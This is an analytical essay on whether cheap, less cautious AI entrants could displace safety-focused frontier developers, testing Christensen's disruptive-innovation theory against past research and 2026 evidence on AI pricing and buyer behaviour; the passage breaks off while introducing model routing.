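# Could cheaper, less cautious entrants displace safety-focused frontier AI developers?

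## Disruptive innovation and the argument for displacement

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading three are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three spend money, computing power and time on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, build filters against misuse, and sometimes withhold a model or refuse a customer. Other companies, many of them Chinese, sell capable models for a fraction of the price and often take fewer precautions. Some observers expect these companies to displace the leaders. They usually rely on disruptive innovation, a theory of how leading companies lose their markets, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School set out in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*.

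AI developers usually charge by the token, the basic unit of text that a model processes. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that anyone can download, run and alter. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a lagging developer copy some of the leader's abilities.

### Christensen's theory

Most innovation is what Christensen called sustaining, meaning that it improves a product in ways its best customers already value. A sustaining innovation can be a small refinement or a large technical advance. Established firms usually beat newcomers at this kind of innovation because they have more resources and more at stake.

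A disruptive innovation starts out worse than the existing product by the usual measures, but has another advantage, typically a lower price or greater convenience, that appeals to customers the leading firms neglect. It then improves until it can take the leading firms' main market. This meaning is narrower than the everyday use of "disruptive" for any startling technology. Horn (2024) explains in *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?* that a disruptive innovation is not a breakthrough, and that hardly any technology is disruptive in itself. Whether a technology is disruptive depends on the business that uses it and the rival that business competes with. A free and capable AI model might threaten a company that makes its money by selling access to its own model, but help a company that rents out the computers to run it.

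Christensen found the pattern among makers of computer disk drives. Established makers led when a new drive stored more data, but when a new drive was smaller, lighter and tougher but no better at storing data, newcomers led and the established makers languished or failed. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a later history of the theory, traces the newcomers' opening to overshoot, which occurs when a product offers more performance than most of its buyers can use or will pay for. Companies tend to improve their products faster than their customers' needs grow, so within a few years a product that suits the typical buyer today will probably offer more than that buyer can use, leaving room for a simpler product.

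*Foundations for Growth*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Christensen co-wrote, proposes a price test for recognising overshoot before the newcomer has won. If buyers in a tier of the market still pay more for further improvements, that tier is not yet overserved, and a cheaper, weaker product cannot disrupt it.

A newcomer can enter at the low end of an existing market or create a new market. In low-end entry, it sells to the least demanding buyers, who will accept a good-enough product at a lower price. This requires a business model that earns an attractive return at that price, so a firm that loses money on every sale does not qualify. In new-market entry, it sells to people who previously bought nothing, as the makers of early personal computers did when computing was still a job for specialists with mainframes. Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor wrote that incumbents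 "ignore" attackers in a new market and "flee" attackers at the low end. Both words appear in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review study that found only weak support for the theory.

Christensen argues that good managers make these choices for good reasons. Middle managers in a large company decide which proposals reach senior executives, and they favor those with high expected margins in a big, known market over those aimed at a small market with uncertain buyers. Existing customers reinforce this preference because they provide the revenue and have no use for an inferior product.

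Retreat can be the more profitable choice too. *Foundations for Growth* gives the example of department stores facing discount retailers. A department store earned a gross margin of 40% and sold through its stock three times a year, for an annual return of 3 × 40% = 120% on the money invested in stock. A discounter earned only 23% but sold through its stock more than five times a year, so it made nearly the same return. If the department store had matched the discounter's prices, it would still have sold through its stock three times a year, and its return would have fallen to 3 × 23%, or about 70%. If it gave the shelf space to cosmetics and fashion instead, at margins of 50% or more, it could earn 150%. So it left paint and kitchen utensils to the discounter. The discounter then had good reason to move into cheap clothing, and the department store again had good reason to give way. Christensen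 called this asymmetric motivation, meaning that the entrant wants the business more than the incumbent wants to keep it.

### Steel minimills

American steel is the standard example of low-end entry. Integrated mills make steel from iron ore, using a blast furnace and then a second furnace. Minimills melt scrap in an electric arc furnace and can run economically at a much smaller scale. Early minimills made only low-grade products such as rebar, the rods that reinforce concrete. The integrated mills earned little from rebar and stopped making it.

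The minimills grew and improved. According to ASM International, Chaparral Steel in Texas began with a capacity of 200,000 tons a year and was producing a million within ten years by constantly upgrading its equipment. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) uses census records to track American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. Minimills' share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24% in 1977 to 81% in 2002. They gained share more slowly in sheet steel, which demands higher quality. They still made only about 15% of it in 1997, but their share rose substantially after that. By 2006, electric arc furnaces produced 57% of the country's raw steel. The Recycled Materials Association's *Mini-Mills on a Roll* attributes this partly to the wider range of products that minimills had learned to make.

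The older technology survived, however. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that competition from minimills drove the less productive integrated plants out of the industry, and that by 2002 the remaining integrated plants were on average as productive as the minimills. Whether the minimills "displaced" the integrated mills depends on whether one looks at rebar, sheet, or the survival of the companies.

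Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares cheap open-weight models to steel minimills, and OpenAI and Anthropic to the integrated producers. It describes both companies as making decisions that suit their current customers but may be wrong for the next five years.

### Careful and less careful developers

The label "safety-focused" has to rest on conduct that outsiders can observe, because almost any AI company will say that it cares about safety. A developer earns the label by diverting staff and computing power from product improvement to safety work, delaying releases for weeks while testers look for dangerous behaviour, and refusing some sales. For example, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

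That episode appears in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, pre-release access for external testers, and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Even the top grades were low, so "safety-focused" is a comparative term, and it fits some parts of a company's behaviour better than others. The reviewers also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, diverged from their companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation.

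A less cautious entrant avoids most of these costs. It may release a model with little testing for dangerous abilities, or publish no framework stating which risks would make it withhold a model. The Future of Life Institute found no such framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

Commentary on the AI market often conflates "cheap", "open-weight", "Chinese" and "careless". Only the last describes a developer's conduct; the others describe its prices, how it releases its models and where it is based. The categories do overlap in 2026. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observes that no American lab regularly releases open-weight models of frontier quality, and that Chinese developers filled the gap when Meta pulled back. Openness and weak safety also go together to some extent. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026)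 reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with the open-weight ones faring worst.

But the overlap is only partial. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades to an American company (xAI), a Chinese one (DeepSeek) and a European one (Mistral, which came last). Two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored above xAI. A careful developer can sell a small closed model cheaply. It can also test a model thoroughly and then publish the weights, though it cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

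A careful developer can respond to a rival that is cheaper but no less cautious by releasing a cheap model of its own. If the rival is cheaper because it is less cautious, however, matching its price may require the developer to become less cautious too.

### What "displacement" can mean

A prediction that cheap models will displace the frontier developers could mean any of four outcomes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

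- Losing the low-priced tasks. Buyers send routine work, such as summarising documents, to cheap models, and the careful developers keep the difficult and better-paid work. Integrated steelmakers lost rebar in this way.
- Losing most customers. The cheap models take the main market as well, and the careful developers are left with a small group of demanding buyers.
- Losing the technical lead. A less cautious company builds the most capable model in the world.
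- Surviving by giving up the safety work. The careful developers keep their customers, and perhaps their lead, but they do it by cutting the testing, delays and refusals that made them careful.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) shows how easily the first two can be confused. It reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, and warned that American frontier models could become "expensive niche products". The ranking counts tokens on one marketplace, and a company can lose many cheap tokens while still collecting most of the industry's revenue. The ranking is therefore better evidence about low-priced tasks than about the loss of most customers.

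A large market share does not guarantee a technical lead, and a developer with few customers could keep the lead for as long as investors or a government paid for its research. The lead matters for safety regardless of market share, because whoever builds the most capable model is the first to decide how to test it and whether to release it.

The last outcome would hardly show up in market data, because the company's name, revenue and models would all remain. One would have to check whether the company still delays releases, admits outside testers and keeps promises that put it at a disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do.

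### The argument in four premises

Put in Christensen's terms, the case for displacement runs as follows.

1. The leading models give most buyers more capability than they need.
2. Entrants sell their models for much less, and can do so partly because they are less cautious.
3. The entrants' models improve until they serve the main market.
4. The incumbents do not respond in time.

Therefore, cheaper and less cautious entrants displace the safety-focused developers.

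All four premises are empirical, and the following sections test each against the research literature and the AI market of 2025 and 2026.

Mukunda (2026), a columnist and a friend of Christensen's, has argued much of this case in print. In Mukunda's account, frontier developers have built their costs around their most demanding users, while a company that sells last year's level of capability can offer it far more cheaply because it does not pay to advance the frontier. AI developers have only months before cheap products catch up with the best ones, whereas disk-drive makers had years. Distillation is one way entrants could catch up that fast.

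Mukunda also considers the objection to premise 1 that there may be no limit to how much intelligence people can use. Mukunda replies that the theory does not require every customer to have a limit, only that improvements exceed what some customers want and that those customers make up most of the market. Mukunda accepts, however, that the theory might no longer apply if a developer built artificial general intelligence, because the theory describes markets in which products improve gradually and Mukunda treats artificial general intelligence as a sudden leap.

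Mukunda's version leaves out safety. The costs that burden the frontier developers in it are researchers' pay and data centres, and a reckless developer with the same costs would be just as exposed. Much therefore depends on the word "partly" in premise 2, that is, on how much of the price gap comes from caution. If caution accounts for a large share, safety spending is itself a handicap. If it accounts for very little, the careful developers might still lose to cheaper rivals, but cutting their safety work would barely help them.

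The premises also support the four kinds of displacement unequally. If premises 1 and 2 are true, incumbents are at risk of losing the low-priced tasks. For them to lose most customers, premises 3 and 4 must also be true. Even all four premises do not imply that incumbents would lose their technical lead. That requires a further claim, such as that falling revenue would leave them too little money for research. Incumbents could abandon their safety work even if premise 4 is false, because they might respond in time by no longer funding it.

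## How well the theory has survived testing

The argument for displacement is based on Christensen's theory, so its credibility depends partly on how well that theory fits the industries it came from. Journalists and executives have adopted the theory far more eagerly than researchers have tested it. Christensen and colleagues searched for its terms in publications from 1993 to 2016 and found 66,773 articles in general-interest outlets but only 133 in management journals.

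Andrew King, a professor of management, and Baljir Baatartogtokh published the best-known test of the theory in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. Earlier statistical studies had found little support for the theory, but Christensen had replied that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories were the right evidence. King and Baatartogtokh therefore examined Christensen's own case histories.

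### Seventy-seven cases from Christensen's books

The test covered the 77 examples of disruption in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its successor, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Raynor. The examples range from disk drives and steel to meatpacking, fast food and community colleges. This selection favours the theory, because Christensen and Raynor picked the examples to illustrate it.

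King and Baatartogtokh then interviewed people who knew the industries. The journal gave their number as 79, but King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, gives it as 82. Of those 82, 58% were academics, 18% were non-academic authors of book-length histories, 14% had taken part in the industry and 10% were financial analysts. The interviewers promised anonymity and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of the conversation, so that opinions of the theory would not influence the answers.

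The questions covered four elements of the theory. The first was whether the established firms were improving their products before the newcomer arrived, and the second was whether they improved them faster than most customers could absorb. The third was whether the firms could have made a simpler, cheaper and still profitable product for people who were not yet customers, and were legally free to do so. The fourth was whether the leading firms floundered as a result of the innovation, which interviewers explained by telephone could mean losing significant market share. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh resolved the disagreement in the theory's favor.

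| Element | Cases with it | Cases without it | A case without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 (69%) | 24 (31%) | Local butchers, who had used the same tools for decades when the big meatpackers arrived |
| Improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 (22%) | 60 (78%) | Local area networks, whose users found a use for each gain in speed |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) | 30 (39%) | Postal services facing email |
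| Established firms floundered | 48 (62%) | 29 (38%) | Business lenders, for whom credit scoring was a help |
| All four | 7 (9%) | 70 (91%) | |

The seven full matches include Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks.

Overshoot did worst by far. King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find it at least in computing, where processing power doubles every couple of years, but the experts thought it was infrequent even there. Manufacturers often used the extra power to make computers usable for less skilled buyers, as Apple did with the graphical interface of the first Macintosh. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because drawing cost too much, not because hand-drawn films had become better than audiences wanted. A doctor who studies the business of health care could not see what overshoot would mean in surgery, and suggested "too little risk of death?"

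Where experts doubted that incumbents could respond, the obstacle was often a law or a missing skill. American law schools would lose their accreditation if they moved too much teaching online. American airlines could not compete on price until 1978. Timber companies' knowledge of forestry and sawmills did not prepare them to make plastics. Christensen's distinctive claim is that firms fall even though they can respond, so these cases fit an older, simpler account in which firms fall because they can't.

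Premise 1 of the displacement argument, that the leading products give most buyers more than they need, therefore has the weakest record of any of the premises in past industries. It might still hold for AI buyers.

### What the 9% means

A case matched the theory in full only if it had all four elements. Overshoot was the rarest, present in 17 of the 77 cases, and 7 of those 17 also had the other three. Of the 70 cases that did not match in full, 60 lacked overshoot, though some of these may have lacked other elements too.

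One can also ask whether the elements tend to occur together, as they should if they are stages of a single process. If they were unrelated, the expected number of full matches would be

77 × (53/77) × (17/77) × (47/77) × (48/77) ≈ 4.5.

The gap between seven and 4.5 gives the theory little support. Overshoot can hardly happen unless products are improving, so practically all of the 17 overshoot cases must also be among the 53 with improving products. Allowing for that, the expected number is 17 × (47/77) × (48/77) ≈ 6.5. Seven is therefore about what one would expect if overshoot had no connection with whether incumbents were able to respond and floundered anyway.

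Christensen's list consists of innovations he regarded as disruptive, and the 9% is the share of those famous cases that, according to the experts, happened the way the theory describes. It is not a newcomer's chance of success. Estimating that chance would require a list of all the newcomers that tried, including those that failed and left no trace in business books.

Nor should incumbents find it reassuring. They floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, and in 41 of those at least one of the theory's other elements was missing. A leading firm can lose its market to a newcomer without having overshot anybody's needs, and without having had any good way to respond. If Christensen's theory turns out to describe the AI market badly, it follows only that this particular route to displacement is closed. (The 62% rate of floundering is no measure of an incumbent's risk either, since it comes from the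 same hand-picked list.)

### How much an expert survey can prove

King and Baatartogtokh's article drew several published replies. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of responses in the same journal, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School complained that 79 experts is a small panel for 77 industries. Vázquez Sampere added that the theory has more than four elements, and that more than 40 earlier articles had already tested or challenged it.

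The complaint about numbers is fair, since one person's memory and judgement must have settled many of the answers. But random mistakes cannot explain the result. If all 77 cases fit the theory and each expert answered each question correctly with probability *p*, the share of full matches would be *p*⁴. For that share to be 9%, *p* would have to be about 0.55, which is little better than tossing a coin.

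A mistake that pushed many answers in the same direction could distort the results more, and the overshoot question is the most likely source of one. Christensen and Raynor wrote that improvement outruns what customers "in any given tier of the market" can use. King and Baatartogtokh instead asked whether improvement exceeded what "most customers" could absorb, giving the example of word-processing software that gained features faster than people could learn them. An expert could truthfully answer no even if the least demanding buyers, the ones a low-end entrant starts with, had long since stopped paying for improvements. The count of 17 is therefore probably too low, though nobody can tell by how much.

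Some of the theory's sympathisers would drop overshoot altogether. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, the economist Joshua Gans called it a sideshow, because a firm can serve its current customers exactly as they wish and still miss the innovation that ruins it. Christensen and colleagues summarise a reply by Ezra Zuckerman of MIT as also holding that overshoot is not core to the theory. Gans proposed excluding the 24 cases in which products were not improving, arguing that the theory only ever applied to well-run firms that responded to their customers. But he thought "floundered" was too lenient a test of failure, because the theory is about blows from which firms do not recover.

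Baatartogtokh replied in the comments on Gans's post that overshoot supplies both the evidence and the logic for the claim that incumbents leave part of the market open, so the theory loses its explanation without it. Baatartogtokh reads Christensen's books more accurately on this point, though Gans's theory may be better.

Even without overshoot, the theory's other three elements would not coincide often enough to support Christensen's original claim that disruptive innovators displace the leaders "nearly every time". If the three were unrelated, they would coincide in about 20 of the 77 cases, or 26%. The true figure could be higher, but it cannot exceed 47, the number of cases with capable incumbents. The stricter definition of failure that Gans wants could only reduce the number of matches.

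The revision makes premise 1 unnecessary. If Gans is right, evidence that buyers still want more capable models would not show that the developers of those models are safe from displacement.

### Other reasons why leading firms fall

King and Baatartogtokh offered three explanations of their own for the troubles of the 77 industries. They presented these as rough patterns, not as a replacement theory.

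Some firms, including American steelmakers, were already carrying heavy legacy costs, meaning obligations from contracts and investments made in better times. While trade laws kept foreign steel out, managers agreed to generous pensions and health care. When the barriers came down, a shrinking workforce had to earn enough to support a growing number of retirees. Asked by a reporter whether he could have saved Bethlehem Steel, Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, replied, "I don't think Christ could have done it." Minimills had no such obligations, so some of the success credited to their cheap rebar may have come from having no retirees to support.

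In at least 40% of the cases, the advantages of being large had grown. Once railways could carry refrigerated meat, a few plants near the main junctions could supply much of the country at a cost no local butcher could match. In online bookselling, unit costs also fell as volume rose, so whoever got ahead first was likely to take the market, and Borders' superstores went from an asset to a burden. Scale helps whichever firm can best exploit it, which may be an incumbent rather than a newcomer.

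The remaining explanation is the number of entrants, which King and Baatartogtokh identified as a factor in at least 30% of the cases. After the Second World War, new highways set off a rush to build roadside restaurants. Old chains joined in as readily as new ones, but there were many more new ones, so one of them was likely to find the best business model. If, for illustration, fifty entrants each had an independent 3% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The incumbent would probably face a successful entrant even though any given entrant would probably fail. This explanation does not require the incumbent to be blind to the threat or reluctant to respond, and it is relevant to any market that many developers can enter.

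A firm can also respond promptly and still fail. King describes how Kodak, which Christensen advised on its plans for digital photography, became for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. But digital cameras earned thin margins and generated no film sales, and Kodak's legacy obligations were too large for a small business to support. Kodak ended up in bankruptcy proceedings. Its rival Fujifilm made some cameras too, but used its knowledge of chemicals and thin films to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. By 2017 it was a $21 billion company that drew about 5% of its business from digital cameras. According to Premise 4, incumbents are displaced because they respond late, but Kodak's history suggests that a timely response protects an incumbent only if the new market is profitable enough to sustain it.

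### Following every technology in a market

Any list of famous cases is open to selection bias, which better interviews cannot fix. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) avoided this by selecting markets rather than cases. It followed every distinct technology that firms had ever sold in seven markets (electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers). The sample included 36 technologies, over periods of up to 127 years. Technologies counted as distinct if they relied on different scientific principles, as LEDs and incandescent bulbs do.

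Their definitions are stricter than Christensen's. A "lower attack", their equivalent of a potentially disruptive technology, occurs when a new technology enters with worse performance than the dominant one on the measure most customers care about. An "upper attack" occurs when the new technology performs better from the start. "Firm disruption" occurs when a firm selling the new technology overtakes the largest firm selling the technology with the highest market share.

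Several of Christensen's generalisations failed. Incumbents introduced 53% of the technologies that made a lower attack, although under the theory these should come mainly from entrants. Only 12% of these technologies were cheaper than the dominant technology when they appeared. Entrants using a lower attack, who are central to Christensen's theory, accounted for 25% of firm disruptions, while incumbents with new technologies accounted for 62%. The 2011 published version of *Demystifying Disruption* also reports in its abstract that a lower attack significantly reduces the hazard of disruption (the chance that a disruption that has not yet happened will happen in a given year).

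Those percentages represent very few events. Sood and Tellis report that 22% of the 36 technologies, or eight, caused a firm disruption. The 25% that came from entrants with a lower attack is therefore two cases, and the 62% is five. The finding about lower attacks looks especially fragile. Sood and Tellis report that 14% of all the technologies, or five, disrupted a firm through a lower attack. There were 17 lower attacks and 19 upper ones, so about 29% of lower attacks disrupted a leading firm, compared with about 16% of upper attacks. The statistical model, which adjusts for price, performance, firm size and the passage of time, gives the opposite result. With that many adjustments and only eight events, such a model can easily be unstable.

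The study has stronger evidence that one technology rarely replaces another outright. Of the 36 technologies, 45% disrupted nothing. Old and new technologies often coexisted for years, as dot-matrix and laser printers did. In four cases, a technology that had fallen behind in performance regained the lead.

One prediction of the theory did hold up. New technologies that were cheaper at entry were more likely to disrupt both the old technology and the leading firm. Of all the results, this one most favours the displacement argument, because low price is the AI entrants' main attraction, though only about two of the 17 lower attacks in the sample were cheap at the start. A later summary, Sood and Tellis (2014), adds that price mattered less than quality, and that expensive technologies also succeeded when they were better.

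The study is also limited as evidence about AI, because a cheap language model and an expensive one usually work on the same principle, and Sood and Tellis would count them as one technology. They studied contests between technologies, such as LED against incandescent light, and did not test cheaper designs or business models within a technology.

### Disk drives, examined again

Other researchers have since used statistical methods to analyse the disk drive industry, which Christensen originally studied. As computers shrank between the 1970s and the 1990s, their disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5.

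King and Tucci's *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002) found that disk-drive makers with more experience of serving existing customers were more likely to enter the next market. Christensen's theory implies the opposite, because he held that attention to those customers made firms miss the next drive size. The study covered 174 organisations, close to the whole industry from 1976 to 1995. Other things being equal, a firm whose production and sales experience was one standard deviation above average had odds of entering the next market in a given year about 1.9 times those of an average firm. Companies that entered a new market also generally increased their sales, and experience made entry more valuable. King and Tucci inferred that managers entered new markets when their firms had the skills to profit there, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that success made them overlook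 those markets.

The evidence on how promptly incumbents enter a new market supports Christensen more, though. Igami's 2013 draft of a later study, which uses data on five disk-drive sizes, shows that only about half of the incumbents ever adopted a new size, and that those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants. Experienced incumbents may still be quicker than inexperienced ones, even if incumbents as a group are slower than newcomers. The comparison with newcomers is also a little unfair to incumbents, since a newcomer appears in the data only if it adopted the new size.

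*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) weighs three forces that could explain why the incumbents lagged in innovating. An incumbent has reason to wait if its new product would take sales from its old one (cannibalisation), but it also has reason to move early, because doing so can discourage rivals (pre-emption). The third force is the incumbent's cost of innovating, which may be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

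Here is a made-up example of cannibalisation. Suppose that a new drive would earn $150 million and cost $80 million to develop. An entrant would gain $70 million, so it develops the drive. An incumbent already earns $100 million from the old drive, which the new one would wipe out. Its earnings would rise by only $50 million, less than the development cost, so it waits. Now suppose that the incumbent expects a rival to launch the new drive regardless and destroy the old drive's earnings. Waiting would no longer protect the $100 million, so the incumbent has a much stronger reason to develop the new drive itself.

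Igami built a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 in which firms weigh all of this while anticipating one another's moves. The model estimates how readily buyers would swap old drives for new ones, what each kind of firm earned, and how much it cost each kind to innovate, inferred from the firms' actual choices. Igami then simulated the industry with one force removed at a time to see how the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants changed. Igami found that incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals and a substantial cost advantage over entrants, but cannibalisation made them reluctant to innovate and explains at least 57% of the gap.

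So Christensen was right, at least in his original industry, that capable incumbents are slow to adopt a new product. Igami explains the delay differently, and the difference affects what we should predict. Christensen puts much of the blame on how companies choose projects, and a company may keep choosing badly after the danger is obvious. In Igami's model, firms see the danger but delay because the old product is still worth protecting. Such a firm should move once it expects to lose the old profits anyway, and AI developers' price cuts are one place to look for that behaviour. The 57% figure does depend on the model's assumptions, including that firms look ahead rationally, which leaves little room for the managerial blindness that some of Christensen's followers emphasise.

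In a study that Gans describes on Digitopoly, he, Matt Marx and David Hsu found yet another outcome in speech recognition. Across almost six decades of industry records, entrants with disruptive technologies tended to compete with incumbents first and cooperate with them later, which leaves the incumbent in the lead. Most technologies that look inferior stay inferior, so it is costly for an incumbent to put each one into its products. A newcomer has less to lose and can try one out on the market. Once the trial succeeds, everybody can see that the technology works, and the two sides have reason to cooperate. Disney's dealings with Pixar followed the same path, as Disney worked with the computer-animation studio and eventually bought it.

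### Forecasts made in advance

A theory that explains the past can still be useless for predicting the outcome of a contest in progress, such as the one among AI developers. Christensen and his colleagues have used the theory to make forecasts, with mixed results.

The theory's most awkward failure was in disk drives, the industry it came from. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that drive makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drives as they had ignored earlier small formats, and suggested that newcomers would displace companies that stayed with 2.5 inches. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print. They replied that Marks was making "exactly the mistake we warn against." King and Baatartogtokh note that by 2015, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody still made 1.8-inch drives.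 Christensen and Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. Radiation imaging and then magnetic resonance improved so much that ultrasound was limited to specialised uses such as prenatal scans. In both cases the cheaper or smaller product appeared, but the established one kept improving in ways that customers valued.

Christensen answered the theory's critics in 2006. He argued that statistical tests had missed disruption because they measured it crudely, and he pointed to companies that had used the theory to deal with a threat, including Intel under Andy Grove. He also argued that exceptions are useful because they show where a theory needs refining. He and his colleagues gave examples in a 2018 review. A newspaper that kept its lead in the move from print to digital had set up a separate digital venture from the start, and similar findings elsewhere led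 to the rule that incumbents can survive disruption through an autonomous unit. They likewise took King and Baatartogtokh's survey as a sign that the theory needs clearer limits.

This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, and each step may be sensible on its own, but together the steps leave fewer outcomes that could count against the theory. The theory can explain a leader's fall, and the refined version can also explain a leader's survival through a separate unit. If the leader builds the innovation into its existing products and prospers, one can say that it turned a potentially disruptive innovation into a sustaining one. Christensen predicted that the iPhone would fail, and according to King he later classed it as disruptive to personal computers instead of to other phones. Forecasts written down beforehand therefore become the fairest test.

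The 2018 review cites two sets of forecasts. In one, from 2004, Christensen and two co-authors forecast the course of six industries and were right about four. If each forecast were a yes or no, random guessing would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time.

Raynor's more careful test used 48 ventures that Intel had started inside the company. Researchers who did not know how the ventures had turned out classified each one from its business plan. They predicted success for sustaining innovations in markets Intel already led and for disruptive innovations that Intel gave an autonomous unit, and failure for the rest. These predictions of survival were better than chance by a statistically significant margin.

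Raynor then tried the theory on business students at three universities. Each student read six disguised plans from the same set and predicted which ventures would survive. Their picks did no better than the ventures' overall survival rate of about 10%. After a basic lesson in disruption theory, they judged six more, and their ability to pick successes rose by 50%, which would bring them to about 15%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since they had already judged six plans before the lesson.

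The Intel test is the best evidence that the theory can predict anything, and it deserves some weight because the people applying the theory did not know the outcomes. But only about five of the 48 ventures (10%) survived, and Raynor, as Christensen's co-author, was not a neutral tester. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of market leadership. King thinks the results might show only that firms are better at sustaining innovation, which few of the theory's critics would dispute. All 48 ventures belonged to one large, established company, so they cannot show how often a cheap outsider takes a leader's main market.

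## Whether buyers already have more capability than they need

Premise 1 of the displacement argument is that the leading models give most buyers more capability than they need. Such overshoot was rare in the industries King and Baatartogtokh examined (17 of 77 cases). AI buyers leave better records than buyers of steel or disk drives did. They pay by the token, many can switch models by editing a line of code, and one model marketplace publishes weekly usage figures.

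### What would show overshoot

A company that moves to a cheaper model may still have had a use for the better one. It picks the cheaper model whenever the better one's extra value on a task is less than its extra price. If the extra value is close to zero, the better model overshoots the company's needs, and the company would not pay more for it even if it could use it fully. If the extra value is substantial but the extra price is larger, the company is only being thrifty. For example, a thrifty law firm would turn down a stronger model that gained it $3 per contract but cost $5 more. If the price difference fell to $2, the firm would go back to the stronger model, whereas an overshot buyer would stay with the cheaper one.

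A task may also have been easy all along. If a model could already sort a company's emails into folders years ago, the company never needed the extra ability of later models for that task. This differs from overshoot in Christensen's sense, where buyers pay for improvements for a while and then stop. If overshoot is happening in AI, buyers should become satisfied on harder and harder tasks, and cheap models should follow them into the main market. If some tasks were always easy, frontier developers lose those tasks but may not lose others.

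Switching models can take a lot of work, so the model a company uses is an unreliable guide to how much capability it needs. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. A company might therefore ignore a better model it could use, or keep paying for an expensive one it doesn't need.

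### What customers report

Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, comes closest to saying directly that buyers already have more capability than they need. He considers frontier models such as Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra capable enough for about 90% of the dating app's tasks. The estimate comes from a Financial Times report, as retold by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Taken literally, it means that the next improvement would add little to those tasks.

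But this is one executive's judgement, and the remaining 10% of tasks could account for much of the spending. Tinder also has an obvious reason to cut costs, since its estimate of the year's AI spending rose from about $1 million in January to $10 million by July. That increase would explain why it has begun sending some ordinary users' requests to open-weight models, even if the better models were still useful to it.

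AT&T, the American telecommunications company, has moved further toward open models. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, told the New York Times that they accounted for 20% of the company's AI use in May and 40% by September (Tan, 2026, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*). AT&T's target is 70% within a year, according to the Financial Times report that also gave the Tinder estimate. The company processes about 45 billion tokens a day, and Markus put its savings at up to 80%.

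These percentages measure AT&T's workload, not its spending. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* describes a plan to hold employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat in the coming years, not to end it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes an AT&T executive saying that routing cut the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%. A buyer that accepts a small, measured loss of quality for a large saving is being thrifty, at least on those tasks. Call transcription, which AT&T now does with open models tuned on its own data, looks more like a task that was already easy.

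AT&T's case is also weak evidence that less cautious entrants are rising. According to Tan, AT&T researches Chinese models but does not use them, and the open models it runs include Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Some of the work it moved away from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore went to a model from another frontier developer.

Lindy, an AI startup with a little over two dozen employees, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek-V4 after its Anthropic bill grew larger than its payroll. Its chief executive called DeepSeek-V4 ten times cheaper (Michigan Public, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). Lindy shows that a whole business can run on a cheap model. It is harder to tell whether Lindy had stopped valuing the better model, since few companies could keep paying more for a model than for their entire staff.

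### Model routing

Most of these companies use model routing, sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A company can route by fixed rules, use a small program to assess each request, or try the cheap model first and turn to the expensive one if needed. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), a Next Web article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives three examples.

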